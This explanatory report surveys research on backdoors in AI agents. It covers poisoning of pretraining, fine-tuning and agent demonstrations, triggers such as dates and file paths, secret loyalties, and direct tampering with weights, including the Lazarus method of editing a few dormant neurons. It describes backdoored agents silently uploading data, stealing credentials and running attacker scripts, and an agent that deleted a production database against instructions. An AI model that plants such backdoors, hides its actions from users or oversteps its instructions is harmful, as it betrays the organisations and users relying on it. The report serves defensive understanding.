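# Backdoors and hidden access paths in AI agents used by companies and governments

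## What a backdoor in an AI agent is

A backdoor in an AI agent is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately planted and that appears only under a condition they chose. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that turn its output into actions, such as running commands, sending emails or changing files. An agent needs access to an organisation's documents, mailboxes, code or accounts to do useful work, and anyone who secretly controls the agent can use that access too.

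A backdoor is one kind of hidden access path, a route by which an outsider can use an agent or its permissions without the organisation knowing. These paths can run through the model, a component beside it or a stolen credential. Research on backdoors began with image recognition. According to the forum post *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that a small fixed pattern of pixels could make a classifier mislabel a picture while it still labelled ordinary pictures correctly. Researchers then turned to language models, and by 2026 they were planting backdoors in models that operate tools, where a bad output can upload a file.

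### How an agent carries out a task

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to find the overdue supplier invoices and email a list of them to the finance manager. The request goes first to the harness, the software that turns the model's text into actions and returns the results to the model. The harness builds one long text from the organisation's standing instructions (the system message), a description of each available tool, any notes saved from earlier sessions, and the clerk's request. The model then computes a continuation of that text using its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

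Here the continuation is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the invoice search and gives "overdue" as its argument. Nothing has happened yet in the accounting system. The harness recognises the call, runs the search with a credential it holds, and adds the results to the text. The model runs again on the longer text and produces a call to the email tool, containing the manager's address and the list of overdue invoices. The harness sends the email and adds a confirmation to the text. On its third run, the model writes a sentence telling the clerk that the list has been sent. The loop ends because that output contains no tool call.

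The clerk may well read only the last sentence. The harness can check that a call is well formed and that the credential permits it, but the call carries no record of why the model produced it. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a combination of actions can cause harm even when the agent had permission for each one. For example, the clerk's agent has permission to search invoices and send email, so it can send the invoices to a stranger.

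### How many organisations use agents

Large companies have been the fastest to scale up their use of AI agents. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and 40% of those at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously, so these figures should exclude plain chatbots, though they depend on respondents' judgement of their own employers.

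The US Defense Department stands out among government users of AI agents. Its staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and had run more than 1.1 million agent sessions by mid-April, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That is about eleven sessions per agent, so many agents probably saw little use. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes an official who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day, and that frontier models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks. Two days later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a higher figure. Fortune (2026) had already printed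 the 1.7 million figure at the start of the month, so it is probably older. Both figures count everyone who uses the platform, including people who only use a chatbot.

Figures for civilian agencies are less precise. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 AI use cases for 2025, up 69% from 2024. Of those with a known status, nearly 60% were still in the pilot stage or earlier. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 105% because it uses a lower total for 2024. The federal inventory covers all types of AI, and agencies report their own use cases.

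Contract values also cover more than agents, but they show the trend. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) puts the potential value of Defense Department AI contracts at $90.7 billion for the period from September 2023 to March 2026, up from $4.3 billion in the previous batch. Potential value is the most the contracts could be worth, and the whole federal government had committed only $7.2 billion in actual funds.

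### What an outsider could have altered

Most of what goes into the invoice task comes from outside the organisation. The model learned to write tool calls from training data, and someone who slipped material into that data could have taught it an extra behaviour. The weights arrive as a file, which someone could alter or swap in transit. They are packaged with the code that loads them, the template that arranges a conversation into text, and often a compressed version of the model that runs on cheaper hardware. *AGENTQ* (2026) studies backdoors tied to that compression step.

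An agent can also be compromised through parts outside the model. A supplier's tool comes with a description that the model reads and code that the harness runs, and a change to either can redirect an action. Saved notes are added to the model's input at the start of each session, so a false note planted in March can affect a task in May. An outsider who steals the agent's credential can use its access without tampering with the model. At an industry event that MeriTalk covered, Nitin Pillai of the security vendor Appgate listed the lack of individual agent identities among the security gaps in agent deployments. If the invoice agent works under the clerk's own login, the accounting system's log will record the agent's actions as the clerk's.

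Researchers classify these attacks in different ways. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) sorts them by whether they enter through planning, memory or tools. Chu uses seven layers, from the model up to governance, and offers a proof that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Real attacks often cross layers, so the proof describes a limiting case, but a clean scan of the model file is still no evidence that the tools are safe.

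### Trigger and payload

The trigger is the input or circumstance that activates a backdoor, and the payload is what the backdoored agent does once triggered. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger is the year given in the system message and the payload is an extra tool call that uploads data. With this backdoor, the invoice agent would work normally until the new year, then upload a copy of the list elsewhere while still giving the manager the list. An attacker who uses a date as the trigger never has to contact the organisation. In 95–97% of the triggered cases where the malicious call appeared, it came alongside the call the user wanted. The backdoored model also didn't mention the upload to the user. An unaltered model, shown the same upload in its context, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies, so the backdoored model had learned to leave it out.

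Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger in which the payload appears. The false trigger rate, which most papers call the false positive rate, is the share of trials without the trigger in which the payload appears anyway. Papers differ in what they count as an appearance. *SilentCall* counts conversations in which the model emits the malicious call. *AGENTQ* scores the choice of a malicious tool separately from tampering with the arguments of a call. Without the trigger, its models never chose the malicious tool, but argument tampering occurred about 9% of the time on average. The paper calls its backdoor silent on normal traffic, which fits the tool-choice result much better than the argument-tampering result.

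A backdoor with a low false trigger rate can still misfire many times. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports success rates above 94% in every configuration and false trigger rates of at most 0.3% for the triggers it selected. If each of the Pentagon's 1.1 million agent sessions had held one request, a rate of 0.3% would have produced about 3,300 unprompted leaks. Anyone keeping and reading logs would have had a chance to catch the backdoor each time.

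### How a backdoor differs from other failures

A conventional software backdoor might be a single line added to a login program to make it accept a second, secret password. A reviewer who finds the line can see exactly what it does, delete it and rebuild the program, but a backdoor in a model has no such line.

Prompt injection hides instructions in content an agent reads and works without any change to the model. For example, a supplier could send the invoice agent a PDF containing an instruction to forward the ledger, written in white text on a white page. Removing the PDF ends the attack unless the agent has saved something from it to memory. In that case, the effect can appear weeks later, and the attack looks much more like a backdoor.

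Agents also do damage with no attacker involved. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026) treats this separately from poisoning and hijacking, and gives the example of an agent at the startup Replit that deleted a live production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to. Nobody planted that behaviour, but a triggered backdoor could cause the same damage. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to find out whether the behaviour recurs under a particular condition and whether someone planted it.

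### Integrity, and why nobody can read a model like source code

Information security traditionally protects three properties: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), availability (systems run when people need them) and integrity (nobody has tampered with data or systems). A backdoor is a failure of integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three for AI, because outages cost companies money immediately and the research organisation RAND has already produced a detailed framework for defending against the theft of model weights. In an agent, a failure of integrity can also compromise confidentiality, since a tampered model can leak secrets. But protecting confidentiality does not guarantee integrity, because a company can keep its model file safe from theft and still run a model that someone backdoored before the file arrived.

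Checking a model for tampering is harder than checking ordinary software. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, which a reviewer can read. A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the data. No single weight encodes an instruction such as "if the year is 2027, upload the file". The effect of poisoned examples is spread across the same weights that produce the model's useful behaviour.

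Running the model and watching its behavior also has limits. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how far their tampered models had drifted from the originals on ordinary conversations. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, where zero means they are identical. The drift was below 0.006 nats, so someone chatting with such a model about everyday matters would see almost no difference.

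### From bias to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. The crudest form of subversion is broad bias, such as a steady tilt towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions. They worry about it least, because it becomes visible whenever someone asks about the subject. A triggered backdoor is harder to detect, because ordinary questions don't meet the condition that activates it. The most sophisticated form is a secret loyalty, where the model pursues an attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger.

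An attacker who plants a backdoor fixes both the trigger and the behaviour during training. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that a secret loyalty requires the attacker to supply only a goal, and the model works out what serves it in each context. The literature calls the beneficiary of the loyalty the principal. *Secretly loyal AIs* excludes from its definition models that went wrong by accident and models whose allegiance is open. Some cases fall between a backdoor and a full secret loyalty, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* places them on two scales: how wide a range of situations activates the loyalty, and how freely the model chooses its actions.

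Researchers have built triggered backdoors into tool-using agents many times. Banerjee and Aarne describe one outside the laboratory, in which a lone researcher got text into the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and later used it to bypass the model's safeguards.

Lamerton and Roger built the first narrow secret loyalties, using open-weight models (ones anyone can download and alter) of three sizes. The models encouraged users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. At every size, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of those that didn't, and at most 1% of those with a different politician. An ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor, trained for comparison, reached nearly 100% with fewer than a thousand examples, so the loyalty was harder to install. The models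 had no tools and could only talk to users.

Later work has gone further on each scale separately. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* extended the behaviour of the smallest of those models to more kinds of action, but it tested only one model and one principal, and another AI did the scoring. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, by ShayanShamsi, offers small models that favour Coca-Cola or Pepsi, or describe *Shrek* as the best film ever made. Some of them do so whenever the topic comes up, with no planted trigger. That is broad activation, but it is hard to tell from a planted bias.

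*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* states that people can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models, which is true of the narrow kind. The closest example in a released product is Grok 4, which in July 2025 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, called this unintended, and unintended behavior does not meet the definition. The research agenda of May 2026 still listed as an open question whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, but that models might acquire both soon.

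## Planting a backdoor through training data

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. It suits outsiders because developers get most of their data from strangers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent, using a far smaller set of examples that the developer writes, buys or generates.

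An attacker can poison either pretraining or post-training data. Anyone can put up a web page that might be used in pretraining, but its effect on the model has to last through all the later training to be present in the finished agent. Post-training data is harder to access, but each poisoned example in it has a much larger effect.

### From a web page to a deployed agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced poisoned text from the pretraining data to an agent that runs commands on a user's machine. They assume an attacker who can only publish documents and doesn't know how the developer will train the model or what format its conversations will take.

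The team trained three models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. The models used the Qwen3 design and had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly half a million short documents.

Post-training used no poisoned data and had three steps. The model first imitated example answers, about half of them for command-line tasks (supervised fine-tuning). It then learned to prefer the safer of two answers (preference training). Finally, it practised command-line tasks and received a reward for getting them right (reinforcement learning). If the backdoor survived these steps, the trigger would make the finished agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The model only had to learn the server's address, so the attacker could replace the script long after the model went into use.

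In some runs the poison imitated transcripts in which an assistant answers the trigger with the malicious command. In others it stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a changelog or a forum answer. The team also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read. The other was any file path containing the name of Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work. Such paths would turn up on the company's own machines without any help from the attacker. (Some triggers aren't planted strings at all, such as the date in *SilentCall* or the length of the input in an attack called MetaBackdoor.)

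Stated rules worked far better than imitated transcripts. In the 4B model, at the end of post-training, the ordinary trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with stated rules and 3.2% with transcripts, while the rare trigger succeeded on 10.5% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which they did not test separately. The model learns a habit from transcripts, which clean conversations later overwrite, but it learns a stated rule more like a fact about the world, which nothing in post-training corrects. Stated rules are also harder for defenders to find, because a sentence in a changelog is much harder to search for than transcripts full of chat formatting.

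### How often the backdoor fires

Those percentages are not attack success rates in the usual sense. The team ran each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. Their appendix also gives the share of single tries that fired. For the 4B model with stated rules, averaged over three training runs, the results after each stage were:

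| Stage just completed | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes sense when a deployed agent meets the trigger repeatedly, because the attacker needs only one success. That seems fair for the file path, which an agent on the target's machines might see every day, but it probably overstates the attacker's chances with the rare string, which the attacker may be able to place only once.

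The rare trigger also worked unevenly across prompts. If it had the same 1.8% chance of working on every try with every prompt, it would have worked at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of prompts (1 − (1 − 0.018)^32). It did so on only 10.5%, so the successes came from a small group of prompts.

The backdoor was weakest right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format it would later use to act. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it to act as an agent, which also made it better able to produce the malicious command. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor.

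Larger models learned the backdoor better. With the ordinary trigger, the rate of at least one success in 32 tries rose from 13.1% for the 0.6B model to 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 92.7% for the 4B model, although all three were trained on the same amount of poisoned data. Results varied a lot between runs, ranging from 24% to 84% across the three 1.7B runs. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are vastly larger, to be at least as vulnerable. The trend supports this expectation but is based on only three small models.

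Models trained without poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger and did as well as the clean models on ordinary tasks. The ordinary trigger worked just as well on file paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents, so the models had learned the general pattern.

In the experiment, the team mixed the poison directly into FineWeb, a public collection of web text that its makers had already filtered. A real attacker would first have to get half a million documents past the crawler and the filters. Hu and colleagues cite Graf and colleagues (2026), who found that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines. Carlini and colleagues had earlier estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. These findings suggest that an outsider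 could get some poison into training data, but nobody has shown an outsider getting this much in.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Half a million documents seems like a lot compared with the best-known result on poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13B model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

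Before this, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly and colleagues showed that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, almost regardless of their share of the data. When they fine-tuned an already trained chat model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 likewise made little difference.

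On present evidence, the figure of 250 documents does not carry over to agents. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs covering all three model sizes, and the success rate after post-training was zero each time. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare trigger still fired at least once on 1.4% of prompts in the 4B model (about 14 of 1,000). Across all attempts, it fired roughly 22 times in 32,000, or 0.07%. The 1.4% figure comes from one training run, and a run with 50,000 documents gave a lower rate of 0.8%, so the exact value means little. Without the trigger, the success rate on the same tasks was zero, which suggests that a trace of the backdoor survived.

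Counting documents exaggerates the difference in how much poisoned text the two studies used, because Souly and colleagues' documents were much longer. Their 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, while the 2,500 documents in the agent experiment held about 500,000. Similar amounts of poisoned text therefore produced a reliable gibberish backdoor in their study and a command backdoor that barely worked in the agent experiment.

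There are good reasons to expect this. A malicious command has to contain the right address and be valid enough to run, while any nonsense counts as gibberish. The agent must also produce the command in a conversation format that the poison never used. Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor in a pretrained model that had no post-training. When they continued pretraining on clean text, a different backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, slowly weakened. They left open whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training and whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. The agent results suggest yes to both, but no one has yet measured how the required amount of poison grows with complexity.

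### Poisoning the examples that teach an agent to act

An attacker who can reach the post-training data needs far fewer examples. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three ways to plant a backdoor: supplying poisoned examples directly, supplying a base model that already has a backdoor, and tampering with the websites or tools from which a developer collects examples. They tested agents on simulated customer service and simulated websites, and counted an attack as successful if the agent sent user data to an address the attacker had chosen.

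In tests of direct poisoning, an attack using 100 poisoned examples among about 4,000 succeeded 97% of the time on customer service tasks. The success rate fell sharply to 1% with 80 examples and to zero with 40. On web tasks, the attack first had an effect at 225 examples, and it succeeded 99% of the time with 454, which was 1% of the data. Most of these tests used a model with 7 billion weights, but 200 examples were just as effective on one with 32 billion.

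These thresholds vary between experiments. The *SilentCall* researchers ran 161 training runs on a 4B model and never got their backdoor to install with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Installation became common only from about 1,000. They too found that the number of examples mattered and the share did not, since 750 failed even where they made up 49% of the data. The difference from Boisvert and colleagues may come from model size or training method, as the *SilentCall* team trained only a small set of added weights. Chance also affects the result. Four *SilentCall* runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%, but their training loss, the usual measure of how well training is going, was almost identical and would not have alerted a developer.

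The second route, starting from a base model that already contained a backdoor, worked because the backdoor mostly survived the developer's fine-tuning on clean data. A later section covers this persistence.

The third route is specific to agents. Developers often run a strong "teacher" agent on websites and tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper "student" model on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of those websites can hide an instruction in it. If the teacher follows the instruction, the recording contains a demonstration of the attack, and the developer trains the student on it without the attacker ever touching the dataset. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning.

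In the customer service test, 5% of the recordings contained such a demonstration, and the student model then leaked data in 100% of tasks when its input contained the same hidden instruction. On the web tasks, 2.3% of the recordings were poisoned and the attack succeeded 91.65% of the time. The web recordings had also passed through two stages of labelling and quality scoring by other models.

Fine-tuning made the student models follow the trigger dependably. Because the trigger is itself an instruction to leak data, it can also work as ordinary prompt injection, so the team tried it on the models before fine-tuning. It worked 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on the web. This backdoor is less stealthy than one with an innocent-looking trigger, because the attack text is visible both in the training data and when the trigger is used.

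### Attackers who train and publish the model

Companies also download models that strangers have fine-tuned. If one of them is an attacker, that person controls the whole training run and can use as much poisoned data as the attack needs. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-using model to steal credentials once the date in its system message reached 2026. The model made the malicious call in 99.6% of trials with the trigger, on average, and in 0.7% of trials without it.

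Pallakonda and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to plant the behaviour and then reinforcement learning to hide it, arguing that a model trained with only the first step often admits what it has done. The same four researchers contradicted this six months later in *SilentCall*, where supervised fine-tuning alone kept the model silent about the extra call because the replies it learned from never mentioned it.

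Coding agents are a harder target, since they work through long tasks in which the trigger may appear at any point. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put the trigger in material the agent reads while it works, such as a file in a code repository. They counted an attack as successful only if the harness ran the malicious call and the call had its intended effect, such as deleting the user's files or opening a connection for the attacker. They highlight a success rate of 96.2%.

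The attack required many poisoned examples. When there was one poisoned example for every four clean ones, the attack succeeded 33–63% of the time on five real code repositories that were not part of training. With one for every two, it succeeded 84–95% of the time. On tasks resembling the training data, it succeeded more than 85% of the time at both ratios. False triggers occurred in only one setting, where a single repository set off the attack in 25% of clean trials.

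The poisoned examples included written reasoning that identified the trigger and concluded that the model should act on it. When Syros and colleagues removed that reasoning, success on the unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Defenders can look for such reasoning in a model's written plans, where it may reveal the backdoor. But the larger model still reached 61% on familiar tasks without the reasoning. The *SilentCall* examples also contained no added reasoning about the trigger, and that backdoor worked nearly every time on requests like those in its training data. Written reasoning seems to help a backdoor work in new situations, but may not be necessary where the attacker can predict what inputs the agent will receive.

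The backdoor's success rate also depends on the harness. The *Kerkoporta* training examples came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one test of the two models there, the backdoor succeeded 97% and 91% of the time. With no adaptation by the attacker, it succeeded 74% and 77% of the time in Pi, an open-source harness, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. Syros and colleagues could also tie the backdoor to one harness, so that it never succeeded when a particular tool was missing. A buyer who tests a downloaded model in one harness and deploys it in another could therefore miss the backdoor.

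The results suggest that a backdoor need not make a model noticeably worse. They give less support to the paper's claim that a backdoored model can beat the clean original on standard benchmarks, which would tempt people to adopt it. The smaller backdoored model did so on one of two benchmarks, scoring 35.6% against 31.0%, but it had received extra reinforcement learning that the clean model had not, so the comparison favors it. The larger one scored below its clean baseline on both benchmarks unless one excludes the tasks that ran out of time.

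A publisher can also skip the poisoned examples and change the weights directly, as *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) does by reprogramming dormant neurons.

### What data filtering can catch

The obvious defence is to screen the data before training on it. Boisvert and colleagues tested their poisoned examples on four guardrail models, which are built to flag harmful content. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples. One also flagged about half of the harmless customer service examples, because it reacted to addresses and card numbers. Screening is difficult because an agent sometimes should send customer data to a web address, so a filter has to assess the whole task to detect when it shouldn't.

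Hidden instructions are sometimes easier to spot. A guardrail called AprielGuard caught 69% of the examples from poisoned websites with no false alarms, but only about 10% of those from the poisoned customer service tool. Boisvert and colleagues calculate that over 370 poisoned web examples would still get through, well above the 225 that produced the first signs of an attack in direct poisoning. Since those were only the first signs, this screening might still have weakened the backdoor considerably.

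Hu and colleagues argue that filters on pretraining data would need to catch nearly all the poison, because so little of it is enough. Their results for the rare trigger are more encouraging. A filter that removed 90% of the poison would leave about 50,000 documents, and in the 4B run with that many, the rate of at least one success in 32 tries was 0.8%, compared with 20% at the full dose. But a 1.7B model trained on a smaller corpus still reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, so the 4B result isn't a safe general rule. They ran no intermediate doses at 4B for the ordinary trigger, which is more dangerous. Imperfect filtering probably helps, but nobody yet knows how much.

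Poison in training data may not be visible even to someone who looks closely. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack in which one model passes a hidden preference to another through training examples that appear unrelated to that preference. The attack survived filtering by defenders who knew how it worked, and it still worked after a different model paraphrased every example. Deleting suspicious examples doesn't remove the poison, because it lies in statistical patterns spread across the whole dataset.

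In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) created inductive backdoors by fine-tuning models on individually harmless examples. The models generalized from these examples and behaved badly under a condition that the training data had never paired with bad behaviour, so a reviewer could read every example without finding the trigger or the payload.

Both works deal mainly with what models say. Getting an agent to run one exact command this way would probably be harder, because the agent would need a source for the command's details. Filtering looks much weaker against attitudes and loyalties, which need no exact wording. The alternative is to rely less on inspecting the data and more on knowing who supplied it. Hu and colleagues recommend favouring trusted sources, but they doubt that anyone can guarantee clean data at web scale. They consider it more practical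 to check an agent's commands before they run.

### The DeepSeek R1 case

The DeepSeek R1 incident, which Banerjee and Aarne cite as poisoning outside the laboratory, is the closest thing to a real example of poisoning through web pages. A lone researcher reportedly planted jailbreak text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek collected it with its other training data before releasing the model in January 2025.

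The story is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Developers routinely train on public code, and the experiments above show that planted text can affect a finished model. But DeepSeek released R1's weights without its training data, so outsiders can't check whether the planted text was in there. Even if it was, phrases of this kind often work on models that have never seen them before, so a successful jailbreak doesn't show that training caused it. And if the chatbot had web search switched on, it could have fetched the text from the repository, which would make this prompt injection.

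Hu and colleagues could rule out such explanations because they had trained identical models without the poison. No such version of R1 exists, but because its weights are open, someone could run a partial test by using the model offline and comparing the planted text with new, unpublished phrases in the same style. If the planted text worked far better, that would be decent evidence that R1 had learned it in training. Even then, the incident would show a planted phrase weakening a chatbot's refusals, which is a much simpler effect than making an agent run an attacker's command.

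## Planting a backdoor in the model file

An attacker who can alter a finished model file does not need to influence the model's training. Several parties often handle the file on its way from the developer to the organisation that runs it, and an attacker can change the weights or other parts of the file.

### What a download contains and who repackages it

The weights take up nearly all of the space in a model download. The download also includes settings that describe the model's design, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and a chat template, which is a small program that arranges a conversation into the format the model learned in training. Some downloads include further program code, usually because standard software can't run the model's unusual design.

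Developers tend to release weights at full precision, and running a model that way takes expensive hardware. Other people then quantize the model, storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4. Others fine-tune the model for a particular job or merge it with another. They upload the results to a hub such as Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, so a company that believes it is running a well-known developer's model may be running a stranger's version of it.

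*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and template into one file. These files were spread across about 180,000 repositories, and GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantized models on the site. The files carry no signatures or records of who handled them, and users often treat a high download count as a sign of safety.

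### How Lazarus edits the weights

Lazarus, a technique that Microsoft researchers published in November 2026, plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model. According to the paper *Lazare, veni foras*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. It carries along a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored direction for every token in its vocabulary, and the closest match gets the highest score. Lazarus changes the feed-forward part of the last layer, which contains thousands of neurons. Their contributions add up as follows:

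MLP(h) = Σₙ aₙ(h) dₙ, where aₙ(h) = silu(gₙ · h) × (uₙ · h)

Here h is the incoming vector, and gₙ, uₙ and dₙ are the three sets of weights for neuron n. The products gₙ · h and uₙ · h measure how well h matches the first two sets. The function silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) acts as a soft gate that leaves a score of 10 almost unchanged but turns a score of −10 into about −0.0005. A neuron therefore adds almost nothing when its gate score gₙ · h is strongly negative, but can add a large multiple of its output direction dₙ when that score is high.

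Many neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. In two of their three models, the researchers could switch off 128 well-chosen neurons in the last layer and keep the average KL divergence below 0.001. Even the smallest model has more than 12,000 neurons in that layer, so an attacker has plenty to choose from.

The attacker rewrites one dormant neuron to force one token. The new gate weights activate the neuron only when the trigger is present. Its output then pushes the vector so far towards the chosen token that this token outscores all the others. A second neuron responds to the trigger followed by the first token and forces the next one, so the attacker needs about one neuron for each token of the command.

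A few tokens are enough because the command only has to fetch and run a longer script from the attacker's server, as in the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues.

*Lazare, veni foras* also proves that one neuron per token can produce the command with little effect on ordinary predictions, assuming, among other things, that a single direction separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. If switching off the chosen neurons shifts the model's predictions by an average KL divergence of κ, the edit changes predicted probabilities by at most √(κ/2) on average, plus an amount the attacker can make as small as desired. For κ = 0.001, √(κ/2) is about 2.2 percentage points. The bound applies only to the ordinary inputs the attacker used to fit the edit.

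The assumption looks realistic, because simple linear classifiers distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with over 96% accuracy in all three models. But when the trigger appeared in the middle of a task, some of that accuracy came from clues in the surrounding text.

### How well the edit works

The researchers tested the edit mainly with a harmless command that prints a marker. In the results below, the trigger is an ordinary word that appears while the agent is working, either in a tool's output or in the model's own text.

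| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used to fit the edit | Attack success rate | KL divergence on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

Only seven of the 23 Nemotron examples contained the trigger. Adding examples mainly reduced side effects in Nemotron but raised the success rate in Qwen. Nemotron's test was also easier because it used a single harness, while Qwen's included one that was missing from the fitting data.

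The attack on the third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, succeeded 98.7% of the time when the trigger was in the user's request and 100% when the agent encountered it during the task. These figures come from the data the researchers used to choose their settings. The attack on Qwen had succeeded 98.2% of the time at the same stage but only 83.7% in the final test, so Gemma's figures may be too high as well. The paper calls Qwen and Gemma "equally vulnerable", which is hard to reconcile with the Qwen results.

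For most of these scores, the researchers fed the edited model a recorded session and checked which tokens it predicted. This method leaves out the randomness of live generation and anything the agent might have done differently before the trigger appeared. The researchers also let Nemotron generate freely for up to two responses per session. The attack succeeded 98.9% of the time when the trigger was in the request and 98.7% when the model encountered it during the task, so for Nemotron, the recorded sessions seem to predict live results well. They did not run this test on the other two models.

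In the recorded sessions without a trigger, the backdoor did not activate in any of the models. The live test produced a few false activations. For the backdoor designed to respond to a trigger met during the task, the rate was 0.14%, or about 3 in 2,169 sessions.

TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration in which researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos ran an agent on a version of Nemotron with ten altered neurons. The agent spent three turns repairing a web server as asked. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, it issued a command to download and run an outside script.

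Each harness requires commands in its own format, which makes a general-purpose backdoor harder to build. The researchers fitted one edit of 60 neurons to Qwen using examples in 15 formats. The edited model produced the complete action 74.8% of the time in one harness covered by the examples, 26.2% in another, and 40.0% in a harness whose format was not in the examples. In 88 of the 96 failures in the second harness, the command was right but the formatting around it was wrong. An attacker who knows which harness the target uses could avoid much of this difficulty by fitting the edit to that harness alone.

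The edit had little visible effect on ordinary benchmark scores. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Qwen's score fell from 46.6% to 42.0%. That is a difference of four tasks out of 88, with one attempt at each, so it could easily be chance. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the score fell from 61.7% to 57.5% or 60.4%, depending on the trigger, and on the 2026 edition it barely changed.

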